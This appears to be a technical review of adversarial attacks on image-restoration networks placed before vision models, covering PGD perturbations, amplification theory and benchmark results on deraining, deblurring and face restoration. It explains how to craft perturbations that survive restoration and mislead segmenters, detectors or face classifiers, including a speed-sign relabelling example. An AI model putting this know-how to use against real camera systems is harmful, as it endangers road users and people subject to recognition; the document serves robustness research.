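# Adversarial attacks on image restoration that mislead the vision models after it

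## Restoration before recognition, and where an attacker can intervene

Image restoration recovers a clean image from one degraded by, for example, rain, haze, blur, noise or low resolution, now usually with a neural network. Many vision systems place such a network before the recognition model, so that a detector, segmenter or face matcher receives a cleaned image. An adversarial attack on such a system is a small, deliberately computed change that persists through restoration, or grows during it, and makes the recognition model err.

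A street camera in heavy rain records an image x, a grid of pixels that each have three colour values from 0 to 255 (or from 0 to 1 after division by 255). A deraining network f turns x into an image of the same size with the rain streaks removed. A segmentation network g then assigns each pixel of that image a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The network f is the restorer, g is the perception model, and together they form the pipeline g(f(x)).

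### How a restorer learns to restore

Ideally, f would train on pairs of frames showing the same street at the same moment, with and without rain, but no camera can record both. *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (2025), a survey of restoration for traffic scenes, describes the usual workaround, which is to add a layer of streaks S to a rain-free frame B and use the sum O = B + S as the rainy input. B is then the exact target for the restored frame. In *FluidRain*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a video derainer on such pairs, mainly with the ℓ1 loss, which sums the absolute pixel differences between the restored and clean frames. Training adjusts the weights of f to reduce that sum.

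The loss has no term for g's output on the restored image. It penalizes an error in the grey of a kerb exactly as much as the same error in open sky, although only the first is likely to matter to a segmenter. The loss also doesn't cover rain outside the training set. *Cross-Scenario Deraining Adaptation with Unpaired Data* (2026) reports that most current derainers get markedly worse on another dataset, where they either leave streaks behind or introduce artifacts by deraining too hard. An attacker's input is even further from the training data. *NAPPure* (2025), a work on cleaning attacked images, describes restoration as dealing with naturally occurring corruption, whereas an attack can count as the worst case of corruption.

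Perception models are mostly trained on clean images, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Restore What Matters*, their work on face recognition. The restorer f lets the operator handle the effects of weather before an image reaches such a model, without changing the model itself.

### Scores for images and scores for recognition

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) scores a restored image by its pixel error against a reference. *REVIVE* (2026), a work on repairing images from vandalised vehicle cameras, gives the standard formula:

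PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. PSNR is measured in decibels, and higher is better. If every value in an image is off by 4 on the 0–255 scale, the PSNR is about 36 dB. The twelve networks that Wang and colleagues compare on the synthetic benchmark RainSynComplex score between 26.5 and 31.5 dB. By this score, a change of 4 levels in every pixel is smaller than the error that a good derainer can leave.

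The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local structure and normally ranges from 0 to 1, with higher being better. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures the distance between two images in the internal features of a pretrained network, so lower means more alike. A model can score better on one metric and worse on another. On RainSynComplex, FluidRain has a slightly better PSNR than the general-purpose restorer Restormer (30.18 dB against 30.07) but a clearly worse LPIPS (0.178 against 0.130).

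The basic score for a segmenter is intersection over union. If the road covers 1,000 pixels and the segmenter labels 900 pixels as road, 800 of them correctly, the intersection is 800 and the union is 1,100, which gives a score of 0.73. Averaging over the classes gives mean intersection over union (mIoU). Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct when its overlap with a true box passes a threshold, often 0.5, and AP summarises how precision changes as the detector reports more of the objects. Some benchmarks average AP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter.

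### What restoration does when nobody attacks

When there is no attack, restoration can make street scenes much easier to segment. *RainDancer* (2026) compares eleven derainers on rainy street videos from the CamVid+ dataset, using the small segmenter ENet on their output. ENet's mIoU is 32.2% without deraining, 45.5% to 51.0% with it, depending on the derainer, and 51.1% on clean frames. Restoration also helps detectors. In *CoRE-UIR* (2026), restoring degraded aerial images recovered 75.7% of the accuracy (at the 0.5 threshold) lost by a detector trained only on clean images.

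PSNR predicts these gains poorly. J4RNet, the weakest restorer in the CamVid+ comparison, improves PSNR on the rainy frames by just over 1 dB, yet mIoU rises by 14 points. ENet segments ESTINet's output slightly less accurately than J4RNet's, although ESTINet's PSNR is 7 dB higher. A second segmenter, CGNet, scores higher on the best derained frames than on the clean ones (62.1% against 58.0%), so the clean score is not an upper limit.

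A restorer can also do harm. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran hazy drone images through six dehazers and then through the detector Faster R-CNN in *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing*, a review of methods for aerial and satellite images. The table gives AP at the 0.5 threshold, first for a detector trained on clear images, then for one trained on dehazed images.

| Dehazer | PSNR (dB) | AP, detector trained on clear images | AP, detector trained on dehazed images |
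|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| PSMB-Net | 15.37 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| DehazeFormer | 23.27 | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| DCIL | 16.03 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| ASTA | 17.20 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| LFD-Net | 15.70 | 51.9 | 63.5 |
| SpA-GAN | 14.95 | 47.3 | 63.1 |

With a detector trained on clear images, the two best dehazers raise the score by 9.6 and 6.2 points, and the two worst lower it by 3.5 and 8.1. The largest gain comes from PSMB-Net, whose output is 8 dB worse than DehazeFormer's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to artifacts and unstable textures that spoil the cues a detector needs. Retraining the detector on dehazed images narrows the spread between dehazers from almost 18 points to about 6. Retraining did not solve the problem in their segmentation test, where a U-Net trained on SpA-GAN's output reached an mIoU of only 13.6, against a baseline of 31.0.

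Restoration that helps a detector on average can still hurt it on many individual images. *TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) checks for each image whether restoration raises or lowers the detector's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. On synthetic rain, Restormer helped on average, but 32.5% of the restorations raised the loss. In one case, the detector correctly found a cow in the rainy image but reported a horse, with higher confidence, in the cleaner derained version. On 198 photographs of real rain, deraining every image raised AP from 0.358 to 0.382. Restoring only eight of them, chosen by a predictor of how useful restoration would be, kept 78% of that gain.

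Long-range face recognition benefits about the least from restoration. Guo and colleagues put a network that removes the blur and warping of atmospheric turbulence in front of a face matcher. With false accepts held to one in a thousand, the share of genuine pairs accepted rose from 62.6% to 63.5%. But the share of searches with the right person among the top 20 fell from 87.2% to 86.5%, and the rate of missed identifications rose slightly, from 51.2% to 51.6%. They also show a face that looks clearly better after restoration but matches the correct person less well. They explain that a restorer fills in what its training data make likely, such as a symmetrical face, which may differ from the person's actual face.

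An attack that lowers the street camera segmenter's mIoU by five points does about as much damage as a different choice of derainer would. The attack's effect should therefore be measured by comparing g(f(x + δ)) with g(f(x)), where δ is the attacker's change and the image and restorer stay the same. Comparing with the score on clean images would overstate the effect, because part of that gap exists without the attack. The result on the attacked image without restoration, g(x + δ), is also needed to tell whether the restorer passed the damage on, increased it or reduced it.

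### Perturbation, budget and projected gradient descent

The change δ, called the perturbation, holds one number for each colour value in the image. The budget ε limits how far each value may move up or down, usually to a few units of 1/255. Other limits are possible. *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025) also tests an attack that may change only one pixel in a 256 × 256 image, but by any amount, and finds that it still strongly affects dehazers.

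Within the budget the attacker wants the δ that does the most damage. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs when the aim is to maximise. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, a benchmark of attacks on derainers, measure damage by a distance D between the restored image with the perturbation and the restored image without it. One step of PGD is then

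δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign( ∇D( f(x), f(x + δₜ) ) ) )

The gradient ∇D gives, for every value in the image, the direction in which a small change would increase D. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient value is positive or negative, and α sets the step length. The clip returns any value that has left the budget to its edge and keeps x + δ within the range of a valid image. Yu and colleagues start from a random δ inside the budget, set α to ε/4 and take 20 steps, with ε between 1/255 and 8/255.

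Suppose a pixel on the kerb has the value 100 in one colour channel, in units of 1/255. The budget is 4, so α is 1. If the random start sets δ to 3.5, the derainer receives 103.5. If the gradient at this pixel is then +0.02, only the plus sign matters. δ rises by a full step to 4.5, the clip reduces it to 4, and the new pixel value is 104. With a gradient of −0.02, δ would fall to 2.5. For a bright reflection with the value 254, δ can rise no higher than 1, because the maximum pixel value is 255. All pixels change together at each step, and twenty steps are enough to move any of them from one end of the budget to the other and back.

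To attack the segmentation itself, the attacker replaces D with the loss of g on the restored image. The gradient passes backwards through g, then through f. Guo and colleagues use the same chain of derivatives to train a restorer with the errors of the face matcher that follows it. The attacker instead keeps all the weights fixed and changes the input image.

### Three places to intervene

The simplest place to intervene is the digital image, between the camera and the restorer. An attacker who can alter the file or video stream there can add exactly the δ that PGD has computed. In the white-box case, the attacker knows the weights and can calculate gradients directly. In the black-box case, the attacker can only send queries and observe the outputs, or compute δ on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real model. It matters a great deal whether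 the attacker knows that there is a restorer, because a perturbation computed on g alone doesn't account for what f will do to it. An adaptive attack accounts for every stage of the pipeline, including any defence.

An outside attacker often cannot change the image file and must work through the scene or the camera, for instance with a printed pattern or a light source. The scene reaches f only through the lens, the sensor and the image signal processor (ISP), which turns raw sensor data into a colour image and often does some denoising of its own. The attacker needs a model of all these, or at least a good estimate, and loses direct control over single pixel values. A budget of 4/255 has no exact equivalent in a physical scene. Rain and haze can disguise an attack, however. Yu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that use the rain streaks or the haze as the adversarial signal.

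The third place an attacker can intervene is the restorer's weights. An attacker who trains, supplies or modifies f before it is installed does not need to alter any image afterwards. Researchers have tried this in experiments with super-resolution models. The attacker needs access to the model's training or distribution. Knowing g precisely would help, but a rough idea of what kind of model follows f may be enough to choose a target.

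### What the attacker wants

The least ambitious attack aims only to degrade the restored image. The attacker needs only the gradients of f and measures success by the drop in PSNR or SSIM. In *Quaternion-Hadamard Network* (2025), a ten-step gradient attack lowers one dehazer's PSNR from 29.3 dB to 11.0 dB. There is no natural threshold for success, because image quality declines gradually, whereas a classifier's answer either changes or doesn't. *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* notes that no general formula exists for networks whose output is an image.

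Misleading the perception model is a different aim, measured by mIoU, AP or the share of wrong answers. In principle, it requires access to g as well as f. Yu and colleagues target recognition without access to the segmenter by using LPIPS instead of pixel error as the distance D. Their attack pushes the restored image away from the original in the features of a generic pretrained network, on the assumption that this will also disrupt the segmenter's features.

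The hardest attack to notice misleads g while f(x + δ) still looks like a well-restored street. The attacker maximises the loss of g while penalising or limiting visible change in the restored image. An operator who glances at the derained video, or an automatic check on image quality, would then find nothing wrong. Pham's cow shows that a cleaner picture can come with a wrong answer even without an attacker. Image quality can also fall without making recognition worse. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their restorer on the recognition loss alone, PSNR fell from 31.9 to 15.7 dB, but the share of genuine pairs accepted stayed practically the same, at 63.6% against 63.5%. The comparison with an attack is loose, because their restorer had adapted to its matcher and an attacked one has not, but a fall in PSNR alone is still weak evidence that the model after the restorer has been misled.

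## Why a small perturbation can survive or grow in restoration: the theory

A perturbation does damage only if it changes the restored image and that change affects the perception model's loss. For small perturbations, the chain rule combines these two conditions in one formula, which also gives the most damaging perturbation within a given size limit. Theorems about restoration show when a restorer of any architecture must amplify some small changes to its input.

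### The first-order effect on the loss

Let ℓ(z) be the loss of g on an image z. The attacker wants ℓ(f(x + δ)) to be as high as possible. Close to x, the restorer behaves almost like a linear function:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J_f δ

J_f is the Jacobian of f at x, a table of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in output value i per unit of change in input value j. Multiplying the change in the restored image by the gradient of the loss at that image, ∇ℓ, gives the change in the loss:

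ℓ(f(x + δ)) − ℓ(f(x)) ≈ ∇ℓᵀ J_f δ = sᵀδ, where s = J_fᵀ ∇ℓ

The vector s has one entry for each colour value of the input. It measures how fast the loss rises when that value rises, after the change has gone through both networks. Within the budget, the best choice for one value doesn't depend on the others: +ε where s is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each value then adds ε|sⱼ| to the loss, so the largest possible effect is

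ε · Σⱼ |sⱼ|

or ε times the sum of the absolute entries of J_fᵀ∇ℓ. A PGD step moves in exactly this direction, and PGD recalculates s after every step because the networks are not really linear.

Invisible changes can be enough because the sum has so many terms. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. If every |sⱼ| is 0.0001 and the budget is 4/255, changing a single value can raise the loss by less than two millionths, but changing all of them can raise it by about 0.31. For a classifier with the usual logarithmic loss, that increase lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.44. Random noise of the same size typically has an effect about 440 times smaller (the square root of 196,608), because most of its contributions cancel. A pipeline can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still fail under attack.

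The restorer enters the formula only through J_fᵀ. If f left every image unchanged, s would equal ∇ℓ and the attack would be on g alone. A restorer makes g harder to attack when it shrinks the changes g is sensitive to, and easier to attack when it enlarges them. A perturbation computed on g alone follows the signs of ∇ℓ, not those of s. The formula is an approximation that holds only for small δ, and a higher loss doesn't always change g's answer.

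### A derainer and an inverse filter

Suppose that a derainer predicts the rain layer R(x) and subtracts it, so f(x) = x − R(x). The perturbation that remains after deraining is approximately

J_f δ = δ − J_R δ

where J_R is the Jacobian of R. Wherever R does not react to δ, the second term is zero and δ passes through unchanged. Take the kerb pixel with value 100 and a predicted rain value of 10, which gives an output of 90. The attacker raises the input to 104. If the rain prediction stays at 10, the output is 94, and the whole perturbation has survived. A prediction of 14 would remove it. A prediction of 6 would give 98, twice the original change.

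A derainer that works as intended can still pass a perturbation through unchanged, because it is trained to leave everything except rain alone, including faint markings and textures only a few grey levels strong. A derainer that removed every small change would also remove those. In this case, an attack can succeed without the restorer amplifying the perturbation, as long as g is sensitive to what comes through.

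Deblurring does amplify. Blur weakens fine patterns, and a deblurrer has to strengthen them again. Say that a blur leaves a narrow stripe pattern with a fraction h = 0.1 of its contrast. Dividing by h would restore the stripes, but would also multiply any noise with the same stripe width by ten. A regularised inverse filter instead multiplies the pattern by

h / (h² + λ)

where the constant λ keeps the gain finite when h is close to zero. With λ = 0.001 the gain is 0.1/0.011, or about 9. If the attacker adds stripes with an amplitude of 1/255 to the blurred image, they come out at about 9/255. The table shows what a larger λ does for the same pattern.

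| λ | Gain | Attacker's stripes of 1/255 become | True contrast recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10/255 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 9.1/255 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5/255 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9/255 | 9% |

The gain always equals the recovered share divided by h, so this filter can't recover the true stripes without strengthening the attacker's. The attacker can also pick the stripe width with the highest gain. For λ = 0.001, that width has h ≈ 0.03 and a gain of almost 16.

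This amplification of noise is standard theory for classical methods. *Ambiguity in Solving Imaging Inverse Problems with Deep-Learning-Based Operators* describes regularization as the usual way to limit it, and notes that no similarly rigorous analysis exists for neural networks. A network can respond to the same stripes differently in different images, so its gain for a pattern is not fixed. But some networks contain an inverse filter. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022) attacked one that applies Wiener deconvolution, a regularized inverse filter, to its internal features. On blurred faces, an attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered the network's PSNR from 22.9 to 11.7 dB. They also tried to turn the "50" on a speed-limit sign into a "90", using blurs 25, 17 and 11 pixels wide. The attack was less effective with smaller blurs,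 as the filter formula would suggest.

A second network in the test, which imitates the steps of gradient descent, fell only from 27.0 to 24.1 dB on the same faces with the same perturbation budget. Both networks receive the exact blur as an input, and both were trained on noisy images. How a network inverts the blur therefore matters a great deal, and a hard restoration problem doesn't make every network equally fragile.

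### Why realistic output requires sensitivity

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove a limit for every deterministic restorer, meaning one that always returns the same output for the same input. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant K, the smallest number for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for all pairs of possible inputs. The degradation must be non-invertible, so that nobody could recover the clean image from the degraded one without error. Rain, blur with noise, and low resolution normally meet this condition.

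Their measure of quality compares two collections of pairs. Real pairs consist of a clean image and its degraded version, and the restorer's pairs consist of a restored image and the degraded image it came from. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, roughly the average distance by which one would have to move the restorer's pairs to turn them into real ones. A small W requires restored images that look real and also fit their inputs. The theorem is

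K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

with two positive constants that depend on the images and the degradation but not on the restorer. Dividing W by four doubles the first term, and as W approaches zero, K grows without limit. The proof establishes that m₁ and m₂ exist without giving their values for natural images, so the theorem predicts a trend and no figure for a particular network.

A number plate shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that a plate is so blurred that one digit could be a 3 or an 8, and that the two sharp versions are a distance β apart. The real pairs include this blurred plate with a sharp 3 and the same blurred plate with a sharp 8. If W is small, the restorer's pairs lie close to nearly all real pairs, including these two. So some input x₁ very near the blurred plate leads to an output near the 3, and another input x₂, also very near, leads to an output near the 8. If each match is within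 a distance r, the two inputs are at most 2r apart and the two outputs at least β − 2r. The ratio of output change to input change is then at least

(β − 2r) / 2r = β/(2r) − 1

Ohayon and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average, to show that such a plate exists with r proportional to √W. Substituting this for r gives the form of the theorem. The degradation can produce both x₁ and x₂, so the instability occurs among ordinary degraded images as well as inputs that only an attacker would make.

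*Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier toy example of this behaviour. The clean "image" is a random point in a disk of radius 1, and the degraded image is the point's horizontal coordinate y. The restorer has to supply the vertical coordinate, for which the paper uses √(1 − y²) · sin(αy). With α = 1, the outputs form one smooth curve and leave most of the disk empty. With α = 50, the curve zigzags over the whole disk, and 1,000 outputs score as almost perfect in a statistical comparison with 1,000 real points. But with this α, changing y from 0 to 0.01 moves the restored coordinate from 0 to 0.48.

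### Tests on super-resolution and faces

To test the trend on real networks, Ohayon and colleagues applied 14 super-resolution models, which enlarge images fourfold, to images with three kinds of degradation. They measured each model's average ratio of output change to input change under a gradient attack with a budget of 1/255. As a stand-in for W, they compared 46,500 pairs of image patches using features from a pretrained network. Models with more realistic pairs had higher ratios under all three degradations. The main plots omit the models furthest from the trend, but these are not counterexamples, because a lower bound allows a restorer to be both unrealistic and unstable. More seriously, all the highly realistic models were trained adversarially, with a second network learning to distinguish restored images from real ones. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of realism from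 the effect of this training method.

The face experiment adds a perception model. Ohayon and colleagues reduced 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels and added noise with a standard deviation of 10/255. The restorer GFPGAN, which produces sharp and realistic faces, enlarged them to 512 × 512, and a classifier labelled each face male or female. The attack changed the small images by up to 16/255 to raise the classifier's probability of "female". A second classifier, which the attack had not used, scored the results. For comparison, they ran the same attack on RRDB, a network they had trained on the same data purely for pixel accuracy, which makes its faces blurrier. They repeated the experiment with an age classifier, this time trying to make faces look older.

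| | GFPGAN | RRDB |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as female, before and after | 63.3% → 72.2% | 59.1% → 56.9% |
| Changed from male to female | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Changed from female to male | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| Average estimated age, before and after | 32.3 → 38.8 | 30.0 → 33.9 |

The attack made GFPGAN add features such as makeup and jewellery to faces whose small versions had hardly changed. Ohayon and colleagues call RRDB robust in comparison, since the share of faces classed as female did not rise. But the classifier's answer changed for 12.8% of individual faces with RRDB, against 9.7% with GFPGAN. Nearly all of GFPGAN's changes went the way the attacker wanted, while RRDB's went both ways. Ohayon and colleagues suspect that classifiers are erratic on faces they rate close to 50%. Without a run using random noise of the same size, we can't tell how many of RRDB's changes the attack caused. In the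 age test, RRDB's faces also moved in the intended direction, by 3.9 years against 6.5 for GFPGAN. The experiment is good evidence that a realistic restorer gives an attacker more control over the result, but weak evidence that training for pixel accuracy makes a pipeline safe.

### How far the theorem reaches

The Lipschitz constant describes only the worst pair of inputs, so a restorer could satisfy the theorem with a single abrupt jump in its output and still be stable on the frames that a street camera records. The average ratios for the 14 models make this unlikely, but they are measurements and do not follow from the theorem.

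The theorem does not involve the perception model g. In the first-order formula, a large J_f δ has no effect on the loss if it is perpendicular to ∇ℓ, for instance if the restorer exaggerates the texture of clouds and the segmenter still labels them as sky. g can also fail when the restorer's gain is only 1, as with the derainer that passes δ through. The product of the Lipschitz constants of f and g is only an upper bound on the pipeline's Lipschitz constant, so a very sensitive restorer doesn't prove that the pipeline is easy to attack.

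An attack that changes the restored image may not have caused an error. If a blurred digit could be a 3 or an 8, an attack that turns one into the other produces another valid restoration, since the image still looks sharp and fits the input. Ohayon and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with the face experiment, where the harm appears once a later model bases a decision on one of several possible images.

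Realism alone does not require sensitivity, either. In another of the paper's examples, the clean value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the degradation adds independent noise of the same variance. Dividing the noisy value by √2 gives outputs with exactly the right distribution and shrinks any change in the input to 71% of its size. But this restorer leaves some noise in its output, and its input-output pairs differ clearly from real pairs of noisy and clean values. The theorem applies to the pairs, so one way to avoid sensitivity is to accept a realistic image that fits its input less well.

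Lastly, the theorem explains little about restorers trained for pixel accuracy. Given the ambiguous plate, such a network tends to output a blurry average of the 3 and the 8, so its W stays fairly large and the lower bound on K is weak. Yet derainers trained on pixel error are also fragile, so their fragility needs another explanation.

### Accurate restorers can be unstable as well

Part of that explanation comes from medical imaging, where networks reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) searched for the small changes to scans that most alter the output of six networks for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography. Barely visible changes produced severe artefacts in the output of several networks. Some artefacts looked like plausible anatomy, so a doctor could not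 easily dismiss them. The other networks withstood tiny changes but often blurred or erased small added details.

Antun and colleagues point out that a classifier has to jump from one answer to another somewhere, so some inputs must lie close to a boundary, whereas an image reconstruction can vary smoothly with its input. They show that some older methods, based on the sparsity of natural images, remained stable under the same changes. However, they had computed those changes for the networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the worst case for the older methods. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues later found that a traditional sparsity method was sensitive too and that the networks were more robust.

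Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, explain how accuracy can produce instability. Suppose that two clean images c₁ and c₂ differ clearly but lead to almost the same degraded images x₁ and x₂. If a restorer recovers both clean images with an error below η, its two outputs are at least ‖c₁ − c₂‖ − 2η apart, and so

K ≥ (‖c₁ − c₂‖ − 2η) / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Two images can differ substantially while their measurements are almost the same. Gottschling and colleagues give an example of a small tumour whose presence changes the image by 0.4 but the measurements by only 0.0056. A network that recovered both versions with errors below 0.0056 would have to magnify some change in the measurements about 70 times. An attacker could then make the tumour appear or disappear with a very small change to the measurements.

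Such pairs are common when measurements are scarce. An MRI scan that records a quarter of the 65,536 values needed for a 256 × 256 image leaves 49,152 independent directions in which the image can change without affecting the measurements. These directions make up the kernel in the title. Training can easily lead a network into this problem, because it favors low error on every training image, even when two images have nearly identical measurements.

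Gottschling and colleagues show that every harmful perturbation is surrounded by a region of other harmful ones. Adding a little noise to an attacked input therefore need not undo the attack, and ordinary random noise has some chance of causing the same damage. They also show that requiring the output to agree with the measurements doesn't help as a defence, since the 3 and the 8 both agree with the blurred plate.

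The argument carries over to deraining, although the theorem assumes a fixed linear measurement. A bright line on the road under light rain can look the same as a plain road under a long streak. A derainer that restored both scenes correctly would have to react to tiny differences between them. But the result holds only if the derainer is accurate on both scenes, so it doesn't apply to a network that outputs a compromise. Ohayon and colleagues stress that a restorer can avoid this instability by being less accurate where the input is ambiguous, whereas a deterministic restorer whose output is realistic and fits the input can't avoid the instability in their own theorem. Neither theorem implies that a derainer that outputs a slightly blurry compromise must be unstable. For such a network, the first-order formula remains the best explanation, with a gain near 1 and a sensitive perception model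 after the derainer.

### Restorers that sample at random

The restriction to deterministic restorers suggests randomness as a remedy. A restorer that draws its output at random can return a 3 on some draws and an 8 on others without being sensitive to tiny changes in the plate. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues prove that, when the degradation is deterministic, a restorer whose output is perfectly realistic and perfectly fits the input must sample from all the clean images that fit it, each with its proper probability. They also trained a deterministic and a random network to fill in missing parts of faces. Extra training against attacks clearly reduced the realism of the deterministic network's output, but hardly affected the realism of the random network's output and made it more varied. Without this training, the random network's output depended little on its random input and was as erratic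 as the deterministic network's.

Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, extend the theory to flow matching, in which a restorer gradually moves a noisy starting image towards a clean one. A network v sets the direction and speed of the movement from time 0 to time 1. To isolate the effect of δ, they keep the random noise the same before and after the attack. In one design, the starting image is the degraded image plus noise, so the attacked and unattacked runs begin ‖δ‖ apart. If ρ is the Lipschitz constant of v with respect to the moving image, the gap grows at most at the rate ρ times its current size, like compound interest. At the end it is at most

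e^ρ · ‖δ‖

or 2.7 times the original change for ρ = 1 and 20 times for ρ = 3. In the other design, the run starts from pure noise and v receives the degraded image at every step. The gap then starts at zero, but δ adds to it throughout. With ρ_c as the Lipschitz constant of v with respect to the degraded image, the final gap is at most

(ρ_c/ρ) · (e^ρ − 1) · ‖δ‖

These are upper bounds, whereas the theorem for deterministic restorers gives a lower bound. Actual growth can be far smaller than the upper bounds, and one network can magnify every difference while another with the same ρ shrinks it.

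Hotegni and colleagues also measured the gain on 3,000 degraded faces. The gain is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change. Their attack uses only queries and limits the perturbation to a root mean square of about 2.5/255 over the image.

| Restorer | How it produces the face | Mean gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | Directly from the degraded image | 3.01 | 7.53 |
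| ELIR | From an encoded first estimate plus noise | 12.82 | 36.00 |
| PMRF | From an estimate of the average fitting face | 0.47 | 2.91 |
| Flow-from-Y | From the degraded image plus noise | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| DiffBIR | From noise, guided by the degraded image | 0.90 | 10.28 |
| BayesFlow | From noise, guided by the degraded image | 0.23 | 0.95 |

Most of the random restorers are much steadier than GFPGAN, as the theory would allow, but randomness doesn't guarantee stability. ELIR is the clear exception, with a mean gain four times GFPGAN's despite its added noise, and DiffBIR magnified one perturbation tenfold. The low gains may partly reflect a weak attack. It made only 40 queries per image to choose 786,432 colour values, so its perturbations may have been close to random noise, which a good restorer removes. A gradient attack could find larger gains. The gains also don't show how many recognitions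 would have changed, because no perception model was run on the faces.

Hotegni and colleagues then trained LipsFlower, a version of flow matching that penalises large changes in v caused by small changes in its input. When restoration started from the degraded image, LipsFlower reduced the mean gain from 0.52 to 0.47 and the largest from 1.74 to 1.16, while PSNR fell by only 0.31 dB. When restoration started from pure noise, it reduced the largest gain from 0.95 to 0.56, but the mean gain rose slightly and PSNR fell by 2.32 dB. The finding that random restorers become robust with almost no loss of quality therefore held only for the design that starts from the degraded image.

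## Experiments on deraining: damage to segmentation and pedestrian detection

A derainer trained to minimize pixel error can let a perturbation through at its original size or magnify it. Yu and colleagues attacked six derainers, then ran a segmenter and a pedestrian detector on the derained images. Their scores imply that the derainers strongly magnified the perturbation. It is less clear how much of the damage to segmentation and detection comes from this magnification, because the benchmark doesn't include results for either model without a derainer.

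### The derainers, the rain and the attack

The six derainers are JORDER-E, RCDNet, MPRNet, PReNet, UMRL and RESCAN, each with about one to four million weights. JORDER-E, RCDNet, PReNet and RESCAN remove rain in repeated stages. MPRNet and RESCAN contain attention modules, which strengthen or weaken the network's internal features depending on the image.

Each derainer was trained and tested on two datasets of images with artificial rain. Rain100H has 1,800 training pairs and 100 test pairs, with streaks so heavy that the rainy test images have a PSNR of only 12.05 dB. RainCityscape has 2,875 training pairs and 100 test pairs of street scenes, and its rainy test images have a PSNR of 19.71 dB. Only RainCityscape has labels for segmentation and detection, so all the recognition results come from its 100 test images. The segmenter is SSeg and the pedestrian detector is Pedestron.

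The attacker knows the derainer's weights and changes the rainy image file. The attack is the 20-step PGD from the kerb example, with ε set to 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. It must start from a random perturbation because at δ = 0 the restored images with and without the perturbation are identical. The distance between them is then at its minimum, so the gradient gives no direction for increasing it.

Yu and colleagues use two distances. The first is pixel error:

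D = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

The second is LPIPS:

D = LPIPS( f(x + δ), f(x) )

Suppose an attack brightens a whole derained street image by 25 levels. The pixel error is large, but the edges and textures stay the same, so LPIPS, which compares features, changes much less. A fine pattern of the same strength on the road surface would have the same pixel error but change the features more.

Yu and colleagues label the pixel-error attack "human vision" and the LPIPS attack "machine vision". Neither formula contains SSeg, Pedestron or any street labels, so the damage to these two models is a transfer effect. In the first-order formula, the attacker replaces ∇ℓ, the gradient of the segmenter's loss, with the gradient of D. This harms the segmenter only to the extent that the two gradients align. An attack on SSeg's own loss would probably damage the segmentation more. But an attacker using either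 distance doesn't need a clean version of the image.

### Scores under attack

Yu and colleagues summarise their results as "mAP", which in their benchmark stands for mean adversarial performance, the average over the four budgets of whichever score is being measured. In object detection, the same abbreviation normally stands for mean average precision. Averaging over budgets can hide a sudden collapse. A pipeline with an mIoU of 70% at 1/255 and 5% at the other three budgets would average 21%. Something similar may have happened here, since Yu and colleagues report that segmentation had already collapsed at 2/255.

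The next table gives the results on RainCityscape. All the scores under attack are averages over the four budgets.

| Derainer | PSNR (dB), no attack | PSNR, pixel-error attack | PSNR, LPIPS attack | mIoU (%), pixel-error attack | mIoU, LPIPS attack | AP (%), pixel-error attack | AP, LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JORDER-E | 32.51 | 12.89 | 20.18 | 28.0 | 23.5 | 65.1 | 60.1 |
| RCDNet | 31.44 | 13.21 | 20.39 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 63.1 | 54.3 |
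| MPRNet | 36.31 | 12.76 | 20.10 | 39.5 | 24.5 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
| PReNet | 33.09 | 13.12 | 20.48 | 11.5 | 22.9 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| UMRL | 30.15 | 12.02 | 19.03 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| RESCAN | 34.90 | 11.13 | 20.44 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 60.7 | 63.8 |

The benchmark plots mIoU and AP without an attack as curves and doesn't print the values. A derainer that Yu and colleagues hardened against attacks gives a rough lower limit for these values. Under the pixel-error attack, SSeg still reached an mIoU of 75.9% on its output, and Pedestron an AP of 74.9%. Both should do at least as well on the unattacked output of the ordinary derainers, because without an attack those derainers have a higher SSIM (0.952 for RCDNet, 0.960 for JORDER-E and 0.981 for MPRNet) than the hardened model (0.940).

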